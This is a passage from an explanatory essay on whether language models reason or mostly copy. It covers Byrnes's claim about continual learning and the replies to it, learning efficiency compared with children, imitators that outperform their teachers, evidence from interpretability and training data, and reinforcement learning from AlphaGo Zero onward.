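Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes proposed it, and the closest existing tests use models trained only on old text. He offered some indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which makes sense if models are good with concepts from training and bad with others. Some people doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. Models also seem more likely to fail in a company's private code when it is full of complications that appear nowhere online. This evidence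 fits his theory, but it also fits a weaker one, in which models can learn new concepts from a prompt, but slowly and unreliably.

### What Byrnes does not claim

Byrnes warns readers not to conclude from the essay that language models are stupid, or that they can't possibly scale to superintelligence. He also expects that somebody will eventually invent a system with real continual learning, but he thinks it will have explicit code for updating its weights.

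He also left open how much of the ability of today's leading models comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning. This confused one reader, since the essay is about language models in general, and developers now train nearly all of them with both. Byrnes admitted he had been a bit sloppy and clarified that he thinks imitation supplies most of what current models can do, though he doesn't hold this view very strongly and the essay doesn't argue for it.

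His claim also goes further than his title. He believes that no kind of training, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, can teach a fixed network to keep learning in this sense. His reason is the same as before, that the weights are frozen during use no matter how they were trained.

Byrnes's claim is about what a model can do after reinforcement learning stops, so it allows that the training itself can teach the model new things. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, and AlphaZero, one of Byrnes's own examples of a real learner, is a reinforcement learning system.

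### Layers and written reasoning

The most technical dispute in the comments was about how many steps of thought a transformer can take in a row. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, perhaps 100 of them in a large model. Each layer does a limited amount of work on the layer below's output for that token and earlier ones. A full trip up the stack, called a forward pass, ends with the choice of the next token. Results can move up the stack and forward along the text, but never back down. If layer 60 works something out about one word, layer 61 can use it when the model processes later words, but layer 5 can't.

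This matters when ideas have to be understood in order. Byrnes argues that no layer can make progress on eigenvectors until earlier layers have processed the idea of a matrix, and then the idea of multiplying by one. If a subject needs more of these steps than the model has layers, the model can't complete them all. It can skip most of the steps in a subject it trained on, because its early layers already have a rich response to words like "matrix".

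A commenter called Alex agreed that current models would fail the linear-algebra test, but thought that scaling them up could plausibly change that. Alex argued that when a model reasons in writing, it can write down what its top layers work out, and its first layer takes that text as input on the next pass. The model also stores its intermediate results for all the text so far. Once it has written a good explanation of matrices, later passes could therefore look up the stored representation of that explanation, much as they use knowledge in the weights.

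A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can take up to a million steps in a row instead of 100. But as another reader pointed out, everything the top layer passes to the bottom has to go through the choice of a token. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits, whereas layers pass thousands of numbers to each other.

Byrnes replied that written reasoning is only more text. The textbook in the prompt probably already says that you can think of a matrix as a linear transformation, so the model gains little by writing the same thing. He treats the book and the model's notes together as an "extended textbook", which the model has to make sense of from scratch on every pass. If no textbook could explain eigenvectors to a newcomer in a single pass, the model's notes couldn't either.

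Alex thought such a text might well exist for some model in the near future. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, for instance by comparing a new concept to one it already knows. The model could write several explanations and learn to notice when one wasn't working. This would be slow and messy, as the development of linear algebra was. By that point Alex was a little less confident, and allowed that a purpose-built learning algorithm might be necessary. Alex also doubted that automating AI research would require continual learning this deep, since the field's main concepts are already in the training data.

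Alex's first point is enough to show that the number of layers alone doesn't make the task impossible. Byrnes's remaining argument is a prediction about how much new understanding a model can put into words and then recover from those words in one pass. He bases this prediction on intuition, and neither he nor Alex has measured it.

Another reader thought the limit Byrnes described came from the transformer architecture rather than from imitation. Within one pass, a transformer can carry out only about as many steps of learning as it has layers, whether its weights came from imitation, reinforcement learning or any other source. A different kind of network, with a large memory that it rewrites as it reads, might be able to imitate a learner. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle but strongly doubted that training would ever find the right weights. The reader seems right that the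 argument is mostly about transformers, and that imitation is relevant mainly because the models people train by imitation are transformers.

### Attempts to copy a learner

Some researchers have tried to copy the ability to learn, which Byrnes says can't be done. In a method called algorithm distillation, they record a reinforcement learning program as it improves, then train a transformer on the whole record, hoping the transformer will learn how to improve. A commenter, glazgogabgolab, offered *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a possible counterexample.

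Byrnes asked whether the imitator ever scored much higher than anything in its training record by finding a strategy absent from that record. He compared the published results to someone watching a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss, then beating it in two. That person has learned how to beat the boss, which is different from learning how to learn. Glazgogabgolab pointed to a graph in which the imitator improved faster than its teacher, but later agreed that it didn't answer Byrnes's question, because the imitator had probably trained on a longer record than the graph showed. Glazgogabgolab still considered other results, in which imitators adapted to tasks unlike those in training, some evidence that the ability to learn can be copied.

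A third reader trained a network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The reader reported that the trained network kept learning until the 100th pull, although its training runs lasted only 50. This shows that a network with fixed weights can imitate some learning for longer than its training runs. But this method only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, which is very little to hold in activations compared with the millions of weights in a game-playing network.

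### Adding the missing ability by other means

If training can't give a fixed network this ability, developers could add it from outside the network, most simply as written memory. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes software projects in which every new copy of Claude receives a short file of notes and can search longer documents. This works to some extent, but models aren't yet very good at writing or using the notes. To write useful notes, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy doesn't, then put it in as few words as possible.

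Even excellent written memory wouldn't meet Byrnes's definition. He imagines giving Grog, a man from 30,000 BC, a database of facts from 1,000 textbooks and asking him to design a laser scanner. Grog could look up the safety limit for a pulsed laser, but he wouldn't know what a laser was. The reader he was answering objected that textbooks contain explanations as well as facts, which is true. Byrnes replies that Grog would still have to spend years studying them.

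A second approach turns text into weights. A commenter called mishka pointed to work by Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a helper network that reads a document and produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights for a language model. The adapter is meant to let the model answer questions as if the document were in its prompt. On a standard reading test, a model of about two billion parameters with the adapter achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. The helper made each adapter in less than a second, while ordinary training took 40 seconds or more.

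The helper also worked on documents much longer than any it was trained on. In one test, the language model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in filler text. For this test, the helper was trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, and the language model could read only about 8,000 tokens at once. With the adapter, the model still recalled the number almost every time from documents of up to 40,000 tokens.

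Byrnes called these ideas cool but said that they weren't real continual learning, and the way the helper is trained supports his view. It is trained to reproduce the answers the model gives with the document in its prompt. If the model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in its prompt, the training provides no better answers to imitate. Doc-to-LoRA does make the information last, and it greatly reduces the memory that long documents take up. Mishka suspected that Byrnes's real complaint was that frozen models lack understanding altogether. But Byrnes credits them with a decent understanding of nearly everything people have written, while doubting that they can add to it.

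A third group of methods changes the weights while the model is in use. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network has learned. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from early 2026, describes two attempts by Google to avoid this. Titans adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. HOPE, a model built with Nested Learning, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks.

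These systems come closer to Byrnes's definition because they have explicit rules for changing weights during use, but nobody has shown that they can build one new idea on another for long. Google's tests measured forgetting and didn't check whether HOPE could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". HOPE was also very small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

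No single method has solved the problem yet. In comparisons on tasks that change over time, methods that rewrite the prompt adapt quickly to each new stage but do worse on later ones. Training a model on its own improved answers builds up knowledge steadily but is poor at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning during use handles changed facts best, though unreliable rewards can disrupt it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, sorts the field by when, where and how a system learns, so two systems described as continual learners may have very little in common. It also finds that recent methods increasingly depart from the classical approach.

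Developers also retrain their models every few months, so one could say that a series of models learns from experience even if no single model does. But people choose much of what goes into the new weights. A closed group of models that trained on its own work would be a continual learning system by Byrnes's definition, even if it learned poorly. He predicts that it wouldn't manage to come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights.

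### Words heard and tokens read

Even during training, when their weights do change, language models need far more material than people do. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, gives a deliberately high estimate that a child hears about 105 million words by the age of four, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. The true number is probably 10 to 100 times smaller. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is about 100,000 times the high estimate and one to ten million times the more likely range.

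The comparison is unfair in two ways. Some of those trillions of words went toward knowledge that a four-year-old doesn't have, such as law and organic chemistry. Children also see, touch and move things, and people answer them when they speak, but a word count doesn't measure this experience.

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, makes a fairer comparison by giving models about as much language as a person gets. Entrants to its main track may use at most 100 million words, and a smaller track allows 10 million. Since 2025, the rules have also limited repetition, so that a model can see at most ten times its track's word limit in total. The organizers test grammar, basic knowledge of the world and other skills. They also check how human-like the models are, for example by comparing the order in which models and children learn words.

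Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded from the first challenge that models can learn robust generalizations about language from this much text, but not yet in a way that resembles human learning. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen et al., 2025) reports similar results. Some entries judged grammar about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but every entry fell short of people on a broader set of language tasks. The organizers also reran the previous year's winning method for comparison, and it scored 63.0 on the main track's language tests, against 58.4 for the new winner.

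Scores in 2026 were still modest. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track as of September 8. The models correctly chose which of two sentences was grammatical 67% to 73% of the time. They scored between 36% and 41% on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would give 37.5%. They scored between 17% and 29% on tracking objects as they move between boxes, a test that had five possible answers per question in 2025, when guessing would have given 20%. These models had learned a fair amount of grammar but not much else. In the 100-million-word track, the best grammar score by May was about 81%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

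Some of the best entries also had help from models trained on far more data. The model that Edman and Fraser (2026) describe in *Qwenfant* led the new multilingual track when they submitted it, scoring 11 points above their baseline. Although this small model was trained on few words, part of its gain came from text that a large language model, trained on vastly more, had summarized and translated.

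The BabyLM models also lack the quick learning that large models have. The organizers had hoped to test them by putting examples in the prompt, but found that models trained on so little data didn't reliably learn in context. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the necessary mechanism appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than even the main track allows. A large model can learn a new plural from two examples, but so far only models trained on an enormous amount of text have been able to do this.

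### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks the lack of continual learning is the main obstacle between current AI and general intelligence. In June 2025 he called it a "huge huge problem". Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on the podcast later that year. He said that models generalize much worse than people do, and that he considers this the most fundamental problem.

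In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this effort would be wasted if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that general intelligence isn't close if they aren't. He accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once instead of separately for every customer, but he thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company or even one day.

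Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that AI would struggle with part of her work, deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because the biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way and nobody is going to build a training program for every small task in every lab. A new human colleague, he argues, could learn the task from a few remarks.

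Others expected faster progress. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel expected labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level would take another 5 to 10 years.

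Patel also finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability. The leading entry in Yang and colleagues' comparison is a small piece of evidence against this. An AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed the entry by running its own experiments on how to learn more from limited text. The entry beat the best one from anyone else by 0.45 points, so it improved data efficiency, but by far too little to close the gap with people.

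A commenter on Patel's essay thought that AI might not need to close the gap in learning efficiency. Even if a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, tens of thousands of copies working at once and pooling what they learn could still learn it sooner than a person would. The commenter admitted that this fails for skills such as winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The argument is a good reply to the claim that inefficient learners can't be useful. It is weaker as evidence of fluid intelligence, because Chollet's measure divides skill by experience, and pooling the experience of many copies doesn't reduce the total.

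### Evolution's head start

A common objection to all these comparisons is that evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, so perhaps we should count that as training too.

*AI Learning Efficiency* answers that the human genome holds only about 700 megabytes of information, which must describe the whole body. Even a small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, takes up about 12 gigabytes, some 17 times as much. Genes also don't vary with the language a child will speak, so they can't contain any language's vocabulary. The essay concludes that what people inherit is more an ability to learn than stored knowledge.

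The size of the genome limits how much evolution could have stored, but it is weak evidence of how useful that information is, since a very good learning procedure might take up hardly any space. Sutskever's argument on Patel's podcast is more persuasive. He argued that evolution may have given people a great deal of help with seeing and moving, which our ancestors did for millions of years, but it can't have prepared anyone specifically for mathematics or programming. People learn those quickly too, which suggests that they have a better general method of learning.

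The objection therefore explains why people learn from so little, but it does not show that models can do the same. It does suggest a different comparison, with pretraining matched to evolution and childhood together, and a person's later learning matched to what a finished model does with its prompt. The trillions of tokens matter much less in that comparison. The important factor is how far a model can get with a subject first introduced in its prompt, which the linear-algebra experiment would measure.

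## The argument that predicting human text builds general reasoning

Tsvi and Byrnes both treat imitation as a way to get the products of human thinking without the thinking itself. Others argue that a model that keeps getting better at predicting human text should eventually have to reason. To predict the last page of a detective story, for example, it has to work out who did it.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

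Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the best-known version of this argument. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, points out that the internet probably contains lists in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Writing such a line is easy: you multiply 89 by 97 and put the product, 8,633, in front. But a language model processes text from left to right, so it gets 8,633 first and has to find the factors. Multiplying primes is still easy when they are hundreds of digits long, but recovering them from their product is extremely hard.

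Yudkowsky uses the example only to show that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, and he doesn't expect models to factor such numbers. He thinks much ordinary text also takes more ability to predict than to write. Scientists can write the results section of a paper after seeing what the experiment found, but a model has to guess the results. Predicting someone's mistakes also requires knowing that person well. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can play a character's errors without being prone to them herself.

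Improving beyond the human level therefore still lowers a model's training loss. A model that could calculate the factors would get a lower loss than one that had to guess them.

This argument is a good reply to the view that models must stop at the human level because people wrote the training text. It is much weaker evidence of what a trained model can do, as some readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected. One thought the post had shown only that the training task is prediction, but had drawn a conclusion about the models. A defender replied that practically any task, even calculating the digits of pi, leaves room for better-than-human performance. That is true, but it makes the claim less interesting, because nobody expects a program to become generally intelligent by calculating pi.

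Text is a more promising task than pi because people used so many kinds of reasoning to write it. But a model can also lower its loss by learning facts, common phrases and writing styles, and it may learn a shortcut in training even when it could have learned the right rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that could look back at all their earlier work with models that saw only the current subtask. Looking back did no harm on familiar kinds of problems but could on unfamiliar ones, because training had favored a simple shortcut that used irrelevant earlier text and failed when that text changed.

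*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) says that next-token prediction takes models quite far toward general capabilities, but describes it as a game that a model can play only once with a given dataset, and with diminishing returns. The paper also says that current models still struggle with tasks they haven't trained for.

The training task alone can't show that models don't reason, so some skeptics make the opposite mistake when they dismiss models as "just" predicting the next word. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that, at one level of description, people also predict what they will see and hear next, which doesn't stop them from reasoning.

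Yudkowsky also said it would be surprising if models ended up thinking the way people do, because the models' task is so different. Research on grammar supports him. In "the dogs that the boy beside the trees feeds are hungry", "feeds" has to agree with "boy" and "are" with "dogs". *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which a 70-billion-parameter model, given two examples, beat people on almost all sentences of this kind. People lose track as more words come between a subject and its verb, whereas a transformer still has access to every earlier word. A model can therefore match or beat people at a task without doing it the same way.

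### How an imitator can beat its teachers

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't explain how a model could become better than the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed one way this can happen. They trained small transformers on chess games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models read each game as a string of moves and never saw a board or the rules. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 learned to play at a level of about 1500, well above any player in their training data.

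They did this by taking something like a majority vote. Suppose three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent:

- All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343.
- Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441.
- The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

With five such experts the figure rises to 83.7%, and with eleven to 92.2%.

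Suppose a model learns to imitate all three. On a question that two of them get right, it gives the right answer a probability of two-thirds. It will be right 70% of the time overall, like each expert, if it chooses at random according to its probabilities, but 78.4% of the time if it always gives the more likely answer.

Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each option with the probability it assigned to that option, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely option. Zhang and colleagues proved that if every expert contributes equally to the answers, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best expert, because its score is the average of theirs. The chess models reached a rating of 1500 at a temperature of 0.001.

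Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. A weak player may play reasonably well until one blunder, but different players blunder in different positions, so the most popular move in a given position is usually not a blunder.

The vote stops helping when the experts make the same mistakes. If all three had learned the same wrong rule, the majority would be right only 70% of the time, the same as each expert alone. If each expert were right only 40% of the time, with independent mistakes, the majority would do worse than a single expert, at 35%.

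The chess models also had a limit, as the one trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't get above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suspect its training games were less varied. Removing random mistakes may be enough to turn 1000-rated play into something like 1500-rated play, but getting from 1500 to 2000 takes ideas that the weaker players lack, and a vote among them won't supply those ideas. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is not evidence of novel abstract reasoning.

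Some of the same researchers later studied other ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial knowledge of it, and trained models on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, a model got over 80% of the facts right. The experts rarely agreed on a wrong answer because there were many possible ones. On yes-or-no questions, a vote among such weak experts would be unreliable.

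Models could also benefit from specialization among the experts they learned from. When each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mostly about those, a model trained on enough experts scored nearly perfectly. This is roughly how a chatbot can know more than a lawyer or chemist about subjects outside their field.

The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know which company a woman works for, and another might know which city that company is in. Working out which city she works in requires combining the two facts. The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right.

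Combining facts that nobody had put together before is reasoning in the ordinary sense, though a very simple kind. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't cover discovering new skills, the ability that Tsvi and Byrnes most doubt models have.

### Procedures as well as facts

If predicting text teaches reasoning, models should learn methods as well as answers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tested this by tracing a model's answers back to its training data.

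They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and gave each one 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions. For every answer, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered its probability. The exact method would be to remove a document, retrain the model and compare, which would cost far too much, so they used an approximation:

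influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, and L(x) is the model's loss on the document. ∇ is how each of these changes as the weights change, and H describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. A document has a large positive influence if training on it changes the weights in a way that makes the answer more likely.

Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, to see whether they contained the answer.

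| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematics questions | 7.4% | 0% |

For mathematics, the influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation. Twenty questions asked for the slope of the line through two points. The 100 most influential documents included the slope formula or code that calculates a slope for 16 of these questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others.

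The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so the most important ones may have been missing. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents in the sample that contained answers to individual steps, and those documents had little influence.

This is good evidence against the idea that a model solves such problems by looking up the answer, but weaker evidence of fluid intelligence. Someone who solves Horn's hospital puzzle by writing an equation is using crystallized intelligence, even if the numbers are new. The documents that helped with one kind of problem mostly didn't help with the others, which suggests that the models had learned separate procedures. That fits the "mostly crystallized" hypothesis, which allows for patterns of thought that serve many tasks.

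### Connecting the dots

The unnamed-function experiment that Demski and Tsvi interpreted differently was one of five in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024). In another, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on noisy distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337", which was really Paris. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers away from it. When asked to identify the hidden city, the model gave the right name without written reasoning 56% of the time, on average over five hidden cities. It could also often pick out a typical local food.

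No single document contained the answer, so the model had to combine evidence from many. A third experiment used biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models didn't estimate the bias very accurately, but for 22 of the 24 models, the researchers could tell from the answers which of the two coins the model had trained on.

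When Treutlein and colleagues put examples in the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task they compared and essentially failed the one with the cities. Byrnes would expect this, since he thinks learning something deeply requires changing the weights. But the comparison was uneven, because the prompts held at most 200 examples, against thousands in training, and the model couldn't reason about them in writing.

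These results go beyond copying, but the model already had a concept for every hidden answer. For example, it could work out that the distances fitted Paris without having to invent the idea of a city. The results were also unreliable for complicated patterns, although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

Later studies found similar inferences. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that could report being risky after developers trained them to choose risky options. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o worked out which chatbot had written a set of replies by using descriptions of chatbots from its training data.

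Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that models generalize from new facts and make up false ones by the same mechanism, which is to associate ideas whether or not one causes the other. If everyone from Lyon in the training data speaks French and happens to own a parrot, a model may conclude that the next person from Lyon also speaks French and owns a parrot. A person would know that only the conclusion about French makes sense.

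### Recall and computation inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it recalls an answer or works it out. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to remove a model's memorized text while keeping its other abilities intact. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies how models function internally.

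Their method relies on a model using some parts of its weights for many texts and other parts for a single memorized passage. Disturbing the shared parts sharply raises the average loss over many texts, while disturbing the parts used for one passage hardly changes it. The researchers measured how much the average loss rose when the weights were changed in different directions, then removed the directions with the least effect from three layers of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

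| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

After the edit, the model could no longer recite most of the passages it had memorized, but it reasoned about as well as before. If it had been reasoning by reciting similar examples, the edit should have damaged its reasoning too.

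Arithmetic is harder to explain. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized sums, or that exact calculation needs specialized weights. So, at least in a small model, something people consider reasoning can depend on narrow machinery. The logic tests don't prove fluid intelligence either, because general machinery may consist of well-practiced habits.

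In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report more direct evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas internally before it answered Austin. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. A model that had simply stored "Austin" as the answer to the whole question wouldn't have behaved like this.

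Other findings of this type are easy to overinterpret. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, used one measurement inside a very small model to tell whether the model was reading a mathematics problem or a factual question, with over 99% accuracy. But a simple program that looked only at the words in the questions was 96% accurate, so the measurement may reflect the vocabulary of mathematics problems rather than reasoning.

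### One factor across many tests

Psychologists infer that people have general intelligence partly because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for the same pattern in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. They found a strong general factor, as Haznitrama and colleagues later did.

This is what we would expect if predicting text builds a general ability. If it built only separate skills, we would have no particular reason to expect a model that was good at law questions to be good at chemistry too.

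But a simpler explanation could be that training a larger model on more text improves each skill separately. Suppose that law and chemistry had nothing in common, and that learning one didn't help a model with the other. A larger model trained on ten times as much text would still learn more law and more chemistry, so it would do better on both. Across many models, the two scores would be closely correlated, just as cities with more dentists have more bakeries because both increase with population.

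This explanation is more plausible for models than for people, since models can differ in size and training data by factors of hundreds. Models also share much of their training text, and developers fine-tune many of them from the same base model, so hundreds of models amount to fewer independent cases. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement.

A better test would compare models of the same size trained on equal amounts of text with different mixtures of subjects. If a model trained on more law and less chemistry also did better at chemistry, shared data couldn't explain the chemistry result. Even that wouldn't show that the models had much fluid intelligence, because a general factor describes how models differ from one another and could exist even if they all had very little.

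Hendrycks and colleagues measured the abilities separately in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking, which they divide into ten areas worth 10 points each. The areas are based on a theory of human intelligence that grew out of Cattell's and Horn's work. In on-the-spot reasoning, which is close to fluid intelligence, GPT-4 scored 0 and GPT-5 scored 7. Both scored 0 in storing new long-term memories, the area closest to what Byrnes thinks is missing.

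GPT-5's score of seven out of ten is hard to reconcile with the view that models have only crystallized intelligence. But GPT-5 had also gone through extensive reinforcement learning, so its score doesn't show that predicting text was enough. GPT-4, whose training relied much more on prediction, scored zero.

Scores on fluid-reasoning tests can also depend on the format of the questions. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models 200 symbol puzzles in two formats, one with eight answer choices and one with none. Without the choices, GPT-5's score rose from 54% to 60.5%, while the score of Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning turned off, fell from 56% to 38.5%. The nine people who tried each version scored about the same on both. The change of format reversed the order of the two models, so it is hard to tell from such scores how much fluid intelligence a model has.

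### People also rely on copied knowledge

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people get most of their skills by copying others. He thinks humans succeeded as a species mainly because each generation learned from the last and added a little. His account challenges the arguments for doubt, which contrast models with people, who supposedly get their skills by thinking.

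One of Henrich's examples is bitter cassava, a root that can release cyanide. People in the Amazon who live on it make it safe by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it over several days. Most of them can't say what every step is for, and the process would be very hard for one person to work out alone. Boiling removes the bitter taste but leaves some of the poison, so a clever person who skipped the apparently useless steps would slowly poison her family, and the harm might not be obvious for years.

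Henrich also describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior after eating nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers had a strong motive to solve the problem and as much fluid intelligence as anyone else, but they lacked the Yandruwandha's knowledge.

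If Henrich is right, much of what looks like human reasoning is inherited technique, and it is unfair to discount a model's skill just because other people developed it. That would weaken the first step of Tsvi's argument by making a person's skill worse evidence of fluid intelligence, but it wouldn't make a model's skill better evidence that the model can reason. Models still need far more material to copy from than people do.

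Culture also needs new ideas, even if most are small or accidental. Gopnik, who helped develop the view of models as cultural technologies, wrote *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023) with the psychologists Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. The paper argues that children both imitate and innovate, while language models mainly imitate.

In one experiment, children, adults and language models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot with a round base to trace around. Most children aged 3 to 7 chose the teapot, as did nearly all adults. The language models were good at identifying which objects usually go together, but generally did worse than the children at choosing the useful one.

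GPT-4 wasn't far behind the children even then, and newer models would probably find the question easy, so the experiment is now weak evidence of a lasting difference. Gopnik's group has a stronger argument based on how children find things out. Given a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it, children try different combinations until they know which blocks work. They can discover things that nobody has told them. During pretraining, a model can only learn from written accounts of what happened when other people tried things.

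## The argument that reinforcement learning takes models beyond imitation

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model learns from its own attempts, which it can't do while training on other people's text. People who emphasize this stage think the arguments for doubt rest on an outdated premise. A model that found a solution itself didn't copy it, so there is less reason to discount its skill.

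### Learning Go with and without human games

The best-known case of a machine moving beyond imitating people comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, first learned to imitate strong human players by predicting their next moves in about 30 million positions from their games. It then played against versions of itself and learned from the results.

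AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It was given the rules and began by playing random moves against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, using its neural network to judge which were promising. The search usually found a better move than the network's first choice, so training adjusted the network to predict the search's choice, along with the winner of the game. The improved network then made later searches better. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

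For comparison, DeepMind trained a similar network on human games, which predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered opening sequences that professionals had developed over centuries, then later chose some new ones of its own over them. In Tsvi's terms, these were originary ideas.

AlphaGo Zero did not copy its skill from people, but that skill still isn't good evidence of fluid intelligence. It could only play Go, and it needed far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. All that experience would greatly lower its score on Chollet's measure.

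Go is also unusually easy to learn from scratch. Every game has a winner, so even a random player wins about half its games against another random player and can learn from the results. A language model that produced random tokens would almost never solve a math problem, so it would almost never get a reward. Developers therefore start by training models on human text, and the dispute is about how far a model can get beyond that starting point.

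### Rising ceilings

In the debate with Tsvi, Demski said that each stage of training raises the limit on what a model can do. Pretraining can at best bring a model to the level of what people can produce in large amounts. Learning from human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognize as good. In practice the limit is lower, because the reward model captures only part of the raters' judgment and the raters often work in a hurry. Automatic checks raise the limit again, since they can confirm an answer that no rater could have found or judged.

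This last ceiling applies directly only to tasks that can be checked automatically. Demski expected some benefit on other tasks, because ways of reasoning that work on checkable problems should also help there.

Demski then asked how high the ceiling might be. An audience member called TJ had suggested that it might be the *deductive closure* of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from some combination of things people already know. In 1986, for example, the information scientist Don Swanson connected two sets of medical papers. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, which nobody had proposed because the two groups of researchers didn't read each other's work. A model trained on everything people have written could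 look for all such connections.

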